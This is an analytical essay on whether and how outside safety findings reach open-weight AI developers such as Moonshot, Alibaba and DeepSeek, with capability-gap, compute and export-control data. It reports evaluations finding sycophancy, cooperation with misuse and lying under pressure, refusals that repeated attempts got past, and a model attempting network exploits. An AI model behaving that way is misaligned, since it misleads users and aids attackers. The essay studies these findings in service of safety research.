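The independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5 from April 2026 is a useful test case because it specifically criticised the alignment of one follower's model. According to Clark, the evaluators came from Constellation (an AI safety research centre), Anthropic's fellowship programme and eight universities, including Brown, Toronto and Oxford. They compared K2.5 with DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

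The evaluators' automated audit gave K2.5 higher scores for misaligned behaviour, sycophancy and cooperation with misuse. It also found K2.5 more willing than the two American models to follow harmful instructions in a system prompt. K2.5 refused fewer dangerous requests about weapons. It refused requests on sensitive Chinese political topics more often than the American models but less often than DeepSeek V3.2. Clark saw no matching test on sensitive Western topics, which makes it hard to tell political censorship from unfamiliarity with a culture. Clark judges K2.5's safety problems to be less severe than DeepSeek V3.2's.

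Clark does not mention whether the evaluators told Moonshot beforehand or whether Moonshot replied. Moonshot may well have read the evaluation, but Clark's account alone doesn't show that it did.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, three months later. The obvious check is to run the same audit on K3, but later tests measured hacking ability instead. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI, and the UK AI Security Institute ran only a selection of these tests because of how the model was hosted. CAISI had evaluated an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025 and found it the most capable Chinese model at its release. These evaluations can show whether Moonshot's models are catching up in capability, but they don't measure sycophancy.

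*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) did examine misalignment and honesty. It compared K3 with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, none of which was in the K2.5 comparison, so the two sets of results don't form a series. The audit also tested K3 in two set-ups, first on Moonshot's own service with reasoning on and the company's filter active, then from the published weights on another company's computers with reasoning off and no filter. If K3 behaved better in the first set-up, the host, the reasoning setting or the filter could explain it, and only the reasoning setting concerns how the model itself works.

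The missing repeat of the April audit would not be hard to design. A group would run the audit on K2.5 and K3 together, with the same judge and settings, because scores can shift when the model judging the answers changes. The group would also write new scenarios of the same kinds, in case Moonshot had trained on the published ones.

### Why a safer model is not proof of influence

Some followers' models have become safer, whatever the reason. The broadest evidence comes from *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* by Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei (2026). They tested 32 open-weight models of 3 to 235 billion parameters, using harmful requests from five collections and many kinds of jailbreak. The classifier Qwen3Guard judged each response nine times, and the majority decided whether it was safe.

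Two Qwen releases from the second half of 2025, Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507 and Qwen3-Next, were significantly safer than the original Qwen3 and Qwen2.5. DeepSeek's distilled models were consistently less safe than the Qwen and Llama models they were built on. Li and colleagues work for Huawei but report that its openPangu did worse than a Llama model more than a year older.

The scoring method probably exaggerates both findings. For each collection of requests, it uses a model's worst result across several kinds of attack. The original Qwen3 can answer with or without reasoning, and it faced the attacks in both modes. The later Qwen releases are separate reasoning and non-reasoning models, so each had about half as many chances to produce a bad result. The comparison with Qwen2.5, which has only one mode, doesn't have this problem.

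The distilled models face a different disadvantage. They write out their reasoning, and Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer was harmful. The ordinary models they are built on produce no separate reasoning. This can't be a large handicap for every reasoning model, because gpt-oss-20b also reasons and was the safest of the 32. But it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the effect of DeepSeek's distillation on the final answers. The classifier used as the judge, Qwen3Guard, may also be biased. Alibaba made it, and if the company trained its newer chat models on similar definitions of harm, Qwen3Guard would tend to rate their responses as safe.

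If the improvement in Qwen is real, it may reflect a greater commitment to safety at Alibaba, as Li and colleagues suggest. Alibaba could also have responded to business customers, Chinese regulators or its own tests, and better general training could have helped. Mistral's and Zhipu's newer models improved over the same period, and the attack success rate against Mistral's models fell by 40.2% between a 2023 model and one from December 2025. A cause shared by these companies is therefore a more likely explanation than a paper about one of them.

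A comparison with other developers can remove some of this shared trend. If $r$ is the rate of the criticised behaviour, the part of the change that needs a special explanation is

$$E=(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})_{\text{criticised}}-(r_{\text{new}}-r_{\text{old}})_{\text{others}}$$

If, hypothetically, sycophancy fell from 40% to 25% in Moonshot's models after the evaluation, and from 30% to 18% in models from developers nobody had criticised, Moonshot's drop would be 15 points and the others' 12, leaving only 3 points to explain. Even those might be luck, because researchers are more likely to write about a model that scored unusually badly, and a model that did so partly by chance will tend to score better next time. The comparison is also misleading if the other developers read the same criticism and acted on it. DeepSeek, for example, was also in the K2.5 evaluation.

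Timing can make some explanations unlikely. According to Shao's interview, Lambert was startled to learn from one Chinese developer how long its pretraining run had taken, since most American companies keep theirs to a few months. A paper published three months before a model's release could influence the later stages of training but probably not pretraining. So if K3's base model turns out to differ from K2.5's, the April evaluation probably isn't the reason.

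The strongest evidence that a developer acted on a finding is a statement from the developer that names the finding and describes the change, as Anthropic provided in its report on Claude Opus 4.6, which linked to the inoculation prompting experiments. Without such a statement, the most convincing evidence would be a large improvement in exactly the behaviour the paper criticised, with little change in similar behaviours it did not mention.

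### Safety practice at Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek

For the *AI Safety Index*, seven outside experts graded the companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. The panel did not rate Moonshot. The table includes Anthropic, which had the highest overall score.

| Area | Meta | Alibaba | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D+ | D− | F | C+ |
| Risk assessment | D+ | F | F | C+ |
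| Current harms | D− | C− | D− | B− |
| Safety frameworks | C− | D− | F | B− |
| Plans for extreme risks | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance | D+ | D− | F | B |
| Information sharing | D+ | D | D− | B+ |

Meta and DeepSeek both received a D in the previous index, from winter 2025. Meta's grade had since risen, and DeepSeek's had fallen. Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms, an area that includes benchmark scores, privacy and real incidents.

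Of these developers, Meta provides the most complete record of outside testing. Before using Muse Spark widely inside the company, Meta had several outside organisations test it. One, Apollo Research, looked for deception, loss of control and signs that the model could tell when it was being tested. The outside testers also had access to a version without the usual safety training. Meta then summarised Apollo's findings in its safety report. This completed the first two steps early enough to leave time for a change.

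The Future of Life Institute does not describe any change Meta made because of Apollo's findings, or say whether Apollo was free to publish them. The closest example of such a change concerns chemical and biological weapons. Meta judged that Muse Spark without protections met its "high risk" threshold, added protections, and then rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. The change clearly followed testing, but Meta graded its own result and drew on internal tests as well as outside advice. Apollo also had Meta's agreement to work on the model, which puts it in a much stronger position than a university group that sends Meta an unrequested paper about Llama.

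Alibaba and DeepSeek disclose far less. The Future of Life Institute found no published safety framework from either company and no public mention of outside testing before release. Neither company answered its survey. Meta and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) did, and Zhipu stated that it had commissioned no outside testing before release. This may suggest that the Chinese developers pay little attention to alignment, and Lambert's visit gives some support to that view. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that far fewer Chinese than American researchers had developed opinions about long-term risks or wanted to influence those risks, and that the Chinese researchers saw their job as building the best model.

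Those conversations may reflect what people will tell a visitor as much as what they think. Lambert first attributed the researchers' reluctance to humility, then corrected the article to blame an education and a political system that discourage debate about how society should change. An anonymous reader who claimed to work at one of the companies replied that building superintelligence takes people who can think about society and morality, and that an engineering mindset often drowns them out. The reply matches Lambert's impression of the companies, but if the reader does work at one, at least one employee did have opinions on such questions.

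Most of the evidence against the view is about models rather than statements. The next table gives three of the benchmark results that the Future of Life Institute collected in May 2026. HELM Safety and AIR-Bench mainly test whether a model handles harmful requests properly, and higher scores are better. MASK tests whether a model can be pressured into lying, and lower scores are better.

| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | MASK |
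|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-max-preview (Alibaba) | 0.98 | 0.86 | 38.5 |
| GLM 5.1 (Zhipu) | 0.81 | 0.94 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 0.80 | 0.78 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9.9 |

Alibaba's model had the best HELM Safety score of all the models tested, and Zhipu's had the best AIR-Bench score. A company that ignored safety would be unlikely to get such results. According to the index, Alibaba also does safety work in both the Qwen team and its central security team, and discloses more than its peers about its models' misaligned tendencies. Meta's Muse Spark had no results on any of these tests.

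However, Alibaba's model did more than twice as badly as Claude on lying under pressure. This suggests that Alibaba has worked harder on what its models refuse to say than on whether they are honest. Chinese regulation would encourage that. Providers must pass security assessments, and a national standard describes how to carry them out, but no binding national rule explicitly covers risks such as loss of control. The Future of Life Institute suggests that this system may partly explain why Chinese companies make few voluntary commitments. The system also gives outside researchers another way to reach developers, because Chinese standards bodies publish drafts for comment. A draft on how to evaluate a language model's alignment was under review in 2026. A test included in such a standard could reach every large Chinese developer, even if none of them had read the original paper.

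The high Qwen scores also belong to a model that outside researchers can't download. Alibaba keeps the weights of its strongest "max" models private and publishes weaker ones, which are the models these researchers study.

Some Chinese writers on AI reject the word "alignment" without dismissing the problem. Wang Huanchao, a senior researcher at the Tencent Research Institute, calls value alignment a "pseudo-concept" in an essay translated into English. Wang argues that human values conflict, that no company can speak for humanity, and that AI changes people's values while people try to shape AI's. But Wang accepts that the risks are real, and wants companies to disclose the money, computing power and results of their alignment work so that others can audit it. Such disclosure would make the third step of uptake much easier to check. Wang's essay is not the policy of any developer discussed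 here, but it is a reason not to assume that developers who don't use the word "alignment" are unconcerned about the problem.

On balance, "little attention" is too strong for Alibaba, which puts real effort into harmful content and interpretability but reveals little about how it deals with misalignment. DeepSeek is harder to defend, because its model did worse on both harmful-request tests and the company discloses almost nothing. The low grades partly measure disclosure, and the Future of Life Institute admits it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice. Either way, outside researchers can't trace whether a company used their findings if it publishes neither its tests nor the reasons for its decisions.

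### Fixes and the copies already downloaded

Even a developer that accepts a finding can fix only its future releases and its own services. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. It could have stopped distributing the model, but existing copies would have kept working.

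If Meta trained a flaw out of Muse Glimmer, the flaw would remain in every copy of Llama that people kept and in the derivatives built on it. To get the fix, the makers of those derivatives would have to notice the new release, switch to it and repeat their fine-tuning. Many have no reason to, particularly if the old version works for them.

In principle a developer could publish a correction instead of a new model. Suppose the original weights are $W$, and a hospital has fine-tuned them to $W+\delta$. If the developer's correction is $\Delta$, the hospital can compute

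$$W+\delta+\Delta$$

and use the result without retraining. But the developer tested only $W+\Delta$, and the hospital only $W+\delta$. The two changes may interfere, so the hospital would have to run the safety tests again. And a new generation, such as Qwen3.5 after Qwen3, usually comes from a new training run with a different architecture, so there is no correction $\Delta$ to publish.

Derivatives also make it unclear which developer to tell about a problem. If Li and colleagues are right that distillation made DeepSeek's Qwen-based models less safe, Alibaba can't repair them by improving Qwen, and DeepSeek would have to distil again from a better starting point. Casper and colleagues point out that it is harder to establish who is accountable for harm when a model has been modified many times across several countries, and that researchers often can't trace where an open model has gone.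 Anyone who runs the weights can also retrain a model until it loses its safety training, so fixing the original doesn't guarantee that models derived from it will be safe.

Because of this, outside researchers should also report their results to the companies that host open models for others. A hosting company can switch all its customers to a new version within a day. The change reaches people whom neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek could reach, but not those who run the model on their own machines.

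The best time to deliver a finding is before the weights are public. Casper and colleagues recommend staged release, in which a developer first gives limited access, watches for problems and can still change its plans. Meta did something similar with Muse Spark, perhaps for other reasons. For six months before Meta published the weights, outsiders could prompt a close relative of the released model. A group that found a flaw this way had a chance of getting it fixed in every copy. Groups that needed the model's activations had to wait for the weights, and by then it was too late to fix every copy.

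## Choosing which developers to study when the lead or access may change

A project on a Qwen model may take six months, and its results may matter most two or three years later. By then another developer may be building the most capable systems, or Alibaba may have stopped publishing weights. Researchers and funders have to commit before they know whose systems will be most consequential. They can still estimate how likely the lead is to change, and plan work that will keep some value if another developer takes over.

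### How far open and Chinese models trail

Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the Epoch Capabilities Index, has published the most carefully explained estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best models. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the open-weight model with the highest score and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or 8 points on the index (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). This method favors open models, because a model counts as having caught up if it wins in just 5% of resampled scores. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the gap is six months.

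Even six months may underestimate how far open models lag. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. It also notes that leading developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

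Other estimates cover particular skills or countries. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each open model with a closed one that did about as well on 70 hacking tasks, then compared their release dates. The American testing centre CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results, one on hacking and one on furniture assembly, which tests visual and spatial reasoning.

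| Comparison | Measure | Period | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed (Epoch AI) | Many benchmarks | January–May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Open and closed (AISI) | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4–7 |
| Open and closed (Epoch AI) | Furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 |
| Open and closed (Epoch AI) | Hacking | October 2026 | 6–7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models (Digital Watch) | Many benchmarks | April 2026 | About 8 |
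| Chinese and American (Epoch AI) | Many benchmarks | From 2023 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |

One widely quoted figure makes the gap look much smaller. Stanford's AI Index put the best Chinese model only 2.7% behind the best American one in March 2026, The Next Web (2026) reports. The figure compares their ratings of 1,464 and 1,503 on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers. Arena's scale has no meaningful zero, so the percentage difference between two ratings means very little. On a chess-style scale like Arena's, a 39-point lead means people prefer the stronger model's answer about 56% of the time. Many of those comparisons involve everyday questions that both models can answer well.

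### Kimi K3 and the case for a change of lead

The best evidence that the lead could change is Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced on July 16, 2026, about a month after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out. K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that K3 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and better than Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot itself wrote that K3 trailed both models overall.

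Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, suspected that Moonshot had tuned K3 to the benchmarks in a way that made it somewhat less capable in general. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, fits that suspicion, although it covers only hacking. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the best American models gained full control of the target about 20 times, and K3 never did. K3 was still clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, the strongest earlier open model, which reached only step 11 of the network attack.

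The lead had not changed by November. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists two closed American models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as the top two on its index. But a developer only weeks behind the leaders at one kind of coding could pass them at something else, so different developers may lead in different abilities. Chinese developers also intend to train much larger models. Alibaba announced plans in September for models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters, compared with K3's 2.8 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

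### Computing power

Training such models takes many chips, and China has far fewer than the United States. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the Chinese site at the equivalent of 81,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, and its *Colossus 2* puts the American one at 1.112 million.

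Epoch AI inferred the Horinger figure from satellite images. As Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains, it counted and measured the cooling equipment, then worked out how much heat the equipment could remove to estimate how much power the chips could draw. It then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales and checked the power against the site's substation and backup generators. The estimate could be far off, but even twice the capacity would be only 15% of Colossus 2's.

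The chips at Horinger, in China, draw 170 megawatts, which is 18% of the 946 megawatts drawn by those at Colossus 2, and they do about 40% as much computing per megawatt. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028 and that Colossus 2 will have 1.824 million a year earlier, which would leave Horinger with about 8% of Colossus 2's computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as NVIDIA in 2026, and perhaps only 1% in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

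Comparing two data centres does not directly measure what any developer can train, because three companies share Colossus 2 and Chinese developers also use chips outside China. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that what matters is how much computing power one project can gather. It estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing capacity, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China pooled its chips better than the United States does, it could catch up or take the lead with less total computing power.

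Having much less computing power has also led to only a fairly small gap in capability so far. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing power used for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the index, compared with GPT-5's 150.0.

Distillation may account for some of this. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that America's 16-fold advantage in training compute should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation recovers roughly half of that for China. Anthropic argues that tighter export controls and an end to large-scale distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, but its forecast is in line with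 the think tank's. If the two forecasts are right, the gap could easily widen. If Chinese developers do depend on American models' outputs, that helps them stay close to the leaders more than it helps them get ahead.

It therefore seems possible but unlikely that a Chinese developer will take a general lead in the next two or three years, and the chance for any one company is smaller. If the overall chance were 20% and Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu shared it equally, each would have 5%. Meta may have better odds than any of them because it can buy NVIDIA's chips freely. In April 2026, its closed model Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 151.6 for Kimi K2.6, the best open model at the time, and 158.2 for GPT-5.5.

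### A simple model of the choice

A finding about one developer's model can have its effect in two ways. That developer may lead and act on the finding, or another developer may lead and the finding may transfer to its models and be adopted there. Let $p$ be the chance that the studied developer leads, $t$ the chance that the finding transfers to another leader, and $u$ and $v$ the chances of uptake by the studied developer and by that other leader. The value of the project is then

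$$V=pu+(1-p)tv$$

where 1 would mean that the leading developer is certain to use the finding. The table takes $u=0.1$, $t=0.4$ and $v=0.5$. These numbers are illustrative, since the published cases of transfer and uptake are too few and too selective to give real ones.

| | $p=0.2$ | $p=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the project | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Added by raising $t$ from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
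| Added by doubling $u$ from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

If the studied developer will probably not lead, the researcher gains more from making the finding transfer, for example by repeating the experiment on other model families and after further reinforcement learning, than from building contacts with that developer and testing its newest release. The reverse is true if the developer will probably lead. With these numbers, the two improvements are equally valuable at $p=0.5$. For a Chinese company with a 5% chance of leading, doubling $u$ adds only 0.005.

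The value also falls as $p$ rises, because the studied developer adopts a finding 10% of the time, while a finding reaches another leader $0.4\times0.5=20\%$ of the time. So it can be a mistake to switch to whichever open developer is rising fastest without checking whether it acts on outside findings.

The chance $v$ should also exclude anything the other leader would have discovered by itself. Leading developers have large safety teams, and if they would have found half of these results anyway, $v$ drops to 0.25 and the value at $p=0.2$ drops from 0.18 to 0.10. But $t$ and $v$ are probably linked. A developer is more likely to adopt a method that has been confirmed on several model families, so work on transfer may be worth more than the table shows. The calculation also leaves out cost and timing, and assumes that only one developer leads.

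Its largest omission is harm from models that never lead. Suppose that fixing a follower's model is worth a fraction $d$ of fixing the leader's. Then

$$V=pu+(1-p)(tv+du)$$

With $p=0.2$ and $d=0.5$, the value rises from 0.18 to 0.22, and doubling $u$ adds 0.06 instead of 0.02. At $d=0.75$, doubling $u$ adds 0.08, as much as raising $t$ to 0.6. The choice therefore depends heavily on how much followers' models matter in their own right.

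### Whether followers matter if they never lead

One reason to set $d$ high is that many people use these models. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes Chinese open-weight models as spreading around the world, and download counts support this. Clark adds that most AI policy assumes a few companies control access to capable systems and can step in when something goes wrong, which nobody can do for copies of K3.

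A counterargument is that the number of copies is a poor measure of harm. Most downloads are of small models. A million copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that gives slightly flattering answers may do less harm than one leading model that deceives its users while running a company's servers.

Followers' models also have weaker safeguards. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused its hacking tasks, but that a few repeated attempts got past the refusals. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying exploits in the joint test, and it completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, but small companies with poor security sometimes lack them too.

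Better safety training might not help much against deliberate misuse, since users can often remove it. It is more useful to people who don't want a harmful model, such as a hospital whose chatbot invents answers. Weak safeguards are therefore a better reason to study honesty and accidental misbehaviour in Qwen or Kimi than to train these models to refuse more requests. They are also a reason to research safeguards that are hard to remove.

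The main counterargument is that leading developers encounter new failures first. In April 2026, AISI tested two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began. Outside researchers who depended on weights could not have studied any new problems that came with those abilities. If an open model catches up six months later and the study takes another six, the result appears a year after the leader first encountered the problem. By then, the leader may have solved it or moved to a design in which it no longer occurs.

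Studying a follower's model still has some value after the leading developer has encountered the same failure. A leader can stop a behaviour without finding out why it happened, or without publishing the reason, and followers will then face the same failure with fewer people working on it. Some failures also don't depend on reaching a new level of capability. Qwen's censorship, for example, came from its developer's choices, and outside researchers were well placed to study it. But if a failure does serious harm the first time it occurs, studying a follower's model a year later can't replace work at the leading developer.

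### Meta's changes of policy

A researcher could choose the right developer and still lose access to its models. Meta published the weights of every main Llama release, but launched Muse Spark on April 8, 2026 without them. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* describes this as a first for the company. Meta gave API access only to selected partners, which Fortune called more restrictive than the paid services of Meta's closed rivals. Meta hoped to open later versions but gave no date.

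Four months later Meta changed direction. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that the company released Muse Glimmer on August 10 and promised the weights of a stronger model, Muse Spark 1.2, within weeks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay that set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. Muse Spark Open followed on October 15. According to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026), it first had to pass release criteria based on Meta's own safety framework, so a future model that failed them could stay closed even if Zuckerberg wanted to release it.

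A group that planned a three-year project around Llama in 2025 would have had no new Meta model to use for part of 2026. Muse Spark Open is also much harder to work with than a small Llama. Its 816 billion parameters take up 1,632 GB at 16 bits. Meta advertises that two Mac Studio computers with a combined terabyte of memory can run it, so they must be running a version rounded to about 8 bits or fewer. That version is adequate for prompting but, like any rounded model, a poor basis for interpretability.

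### Restrictions in China and the United States

Several Chinese companies have partly moved to closed models. *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, reports that in spring 2026 Alibaba offered Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only through its cloud service, and Zhipu did the same with GLM-5-Turbo. It attributes this mainly to the need to make money. Researchers lost little at first, because a comparable open model was available. On Epoch AI's index, Qwen3.6-Plus scored 149.1 and the open Kimi K2.6, from the same month, scored 151.6. But if every Chinese developer faces the same pressure to make money, outside researchers can't count on another company releasing a comparable open model each time.

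The Chinese government may also restrict what these companies publish. On October 16, 2026, two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to China's export-control list, 23 of them related to AI. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that companies had to start registering exports of these technologies at once, including licences to foreign users, although the list was still a draft. The public comment period closed on November 15.

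News reports differ on which models the draft covers. The Straits Times describes a rule for models that were trained on "important data", a legal category of sensitive information, and that also have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage and safety. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) treats the training data and the technical thresholds as separate grounds for coverage, and adds a threshold of $10^{26}$ training operations. The second reading would cover many more models. K3 passes the size threshold, while the small Qwen models that most alignment studies use are far below it. A small model could still rank in the top ten on usage because so many people download it.

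The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises automatic licences for exports that involve open-source AI. Six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). This suggests that the government wants to supervise open releases rather than end them. But registration also gives it a record of what each company publishes and a way to refuse releases later. The rules would not cover access through websites and APIs, so if the government tightened the rules, researchers would lose access to the weights but could still query the models.

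The United States had no comparable restriction on publishing weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a new White House framework reviews certain closed models for hacking risks before release and reportedly leaves out open ones. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body to which companies would submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily and later perhaps by law. If such a rule covered open weights, the review could be the last chance to fix a flaw in every copy. It could also delay or block a release that researchers were counting on.

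Researchers who rely on closed models can also lose access suddenly. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, inside and outside the country, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, as Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported. The order followed concern about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against hacking uses, and it was the first known use of export controls against a particular leading model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic's older models stayed available. Researchers experimenting on Fable 5 would have had to stop, while those using a downloaded Qwen model could have continued.

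### Hedges against a change of lead or access

The cheapest protection against losing access to a model is to keep a copy of its weights. AISI describes open weights as a dependable base that providers can't change or withdraw, which is true only for those who have the files. The six models suggested earlier for a small budget, two each from Qwen3, Olmo 3 and Gemma 3, together have 110 billion parameters and take up about 220 GB at 16 bits, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A useful archive also contains the tokenizer, the chat template, the licence as of the download date, and the version of the software that ran the model.

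Archived weights keep old results repeatable, but they do little for a researcher who wants to know about next year's models. Scores on Epoch AI's index rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 13 points a year. If open releases stopped today with the best open model 8 points behind, at that pace it would be about 21 points behind in a year, roughly the distance between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

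Methods that don't depend on one model family stay useful longer. A group can write code that finds the right layer, direction or threshold for each model, instead of hard-coding values that suit Qwen. The same code can then run on whatever a new leader releases, and a closed developer's staff could run it internally. This approach is also the only hedge that raises $t$ directly, but it requires more training runs and doesn't help with questions about one family's peculiarities.

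If the developer of a fully open model such as Olmo stopped work on it, outsiders could use the data and training code to continue the line themselves, although they would need the computing power. Olmo has almost no chance of leading, but setting $p=0$ in the model above still gives a value of $tv=0.20$, slightly more than the 0.18 for a follower that might lead. This assumes that findings transfer from Olmo as well as from Qwen. They may not, because Olmo's models are smaller than the leading ones and have had less reinforcement learning.

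Negotiated access to a closed model offers the most when it works. Suppose an agreement lets a group study a developer with a 60% chance of leading and a 50% chance of acting on the result. With $t$ and $v$ unchanged, the value is

$$0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.4\times0.5=0.38$$

or about twice the 0.18 for the open-weight project. If the same money and time would buy more than two equally informative experiments on open models, the open models are still the better choice. Access of this kind is also the easiest to lose. The June order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, so no contract with Anthropic would have protected a foreign visiting researcher. An agreement can at least settle who may publish, how long a model version stays available, and whether the developer's staff will finish the last test if outsiders are shut out.

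| Hedge | Protects against | Leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archived weights | Withdrawal, changed terms for later downloads, export limits on new releases | Ageing models, and legal limits on using copies already held | Storage and careful records |
| Methods for any family | A new leader or a closed family | Failures found only in the leader's models | Repeated experiments |
| Fully open models | Missing data, and a developer that stops | Weak transfer to larger models | Lower capability |
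| Negotiated access | Studying the wrong developer | Sudden withdrawal and limits on publication | Time, and some independence |

Archiving and writing code that works across model families should be routine for most groups, since both are useful whichever developer leads. Funders can also spread their risk by paying some groups to work on Olmo, some to repeat promising results across Qwen, Gemma and Muse, and a few with good contacts to negotiate access at a leading developer. They would have good reason to move money towards one Chinese developer if two of its successive releases led on private tests and the company showed signs of acting on outside findings, but one strong week on a public leaderboard would not be enough.
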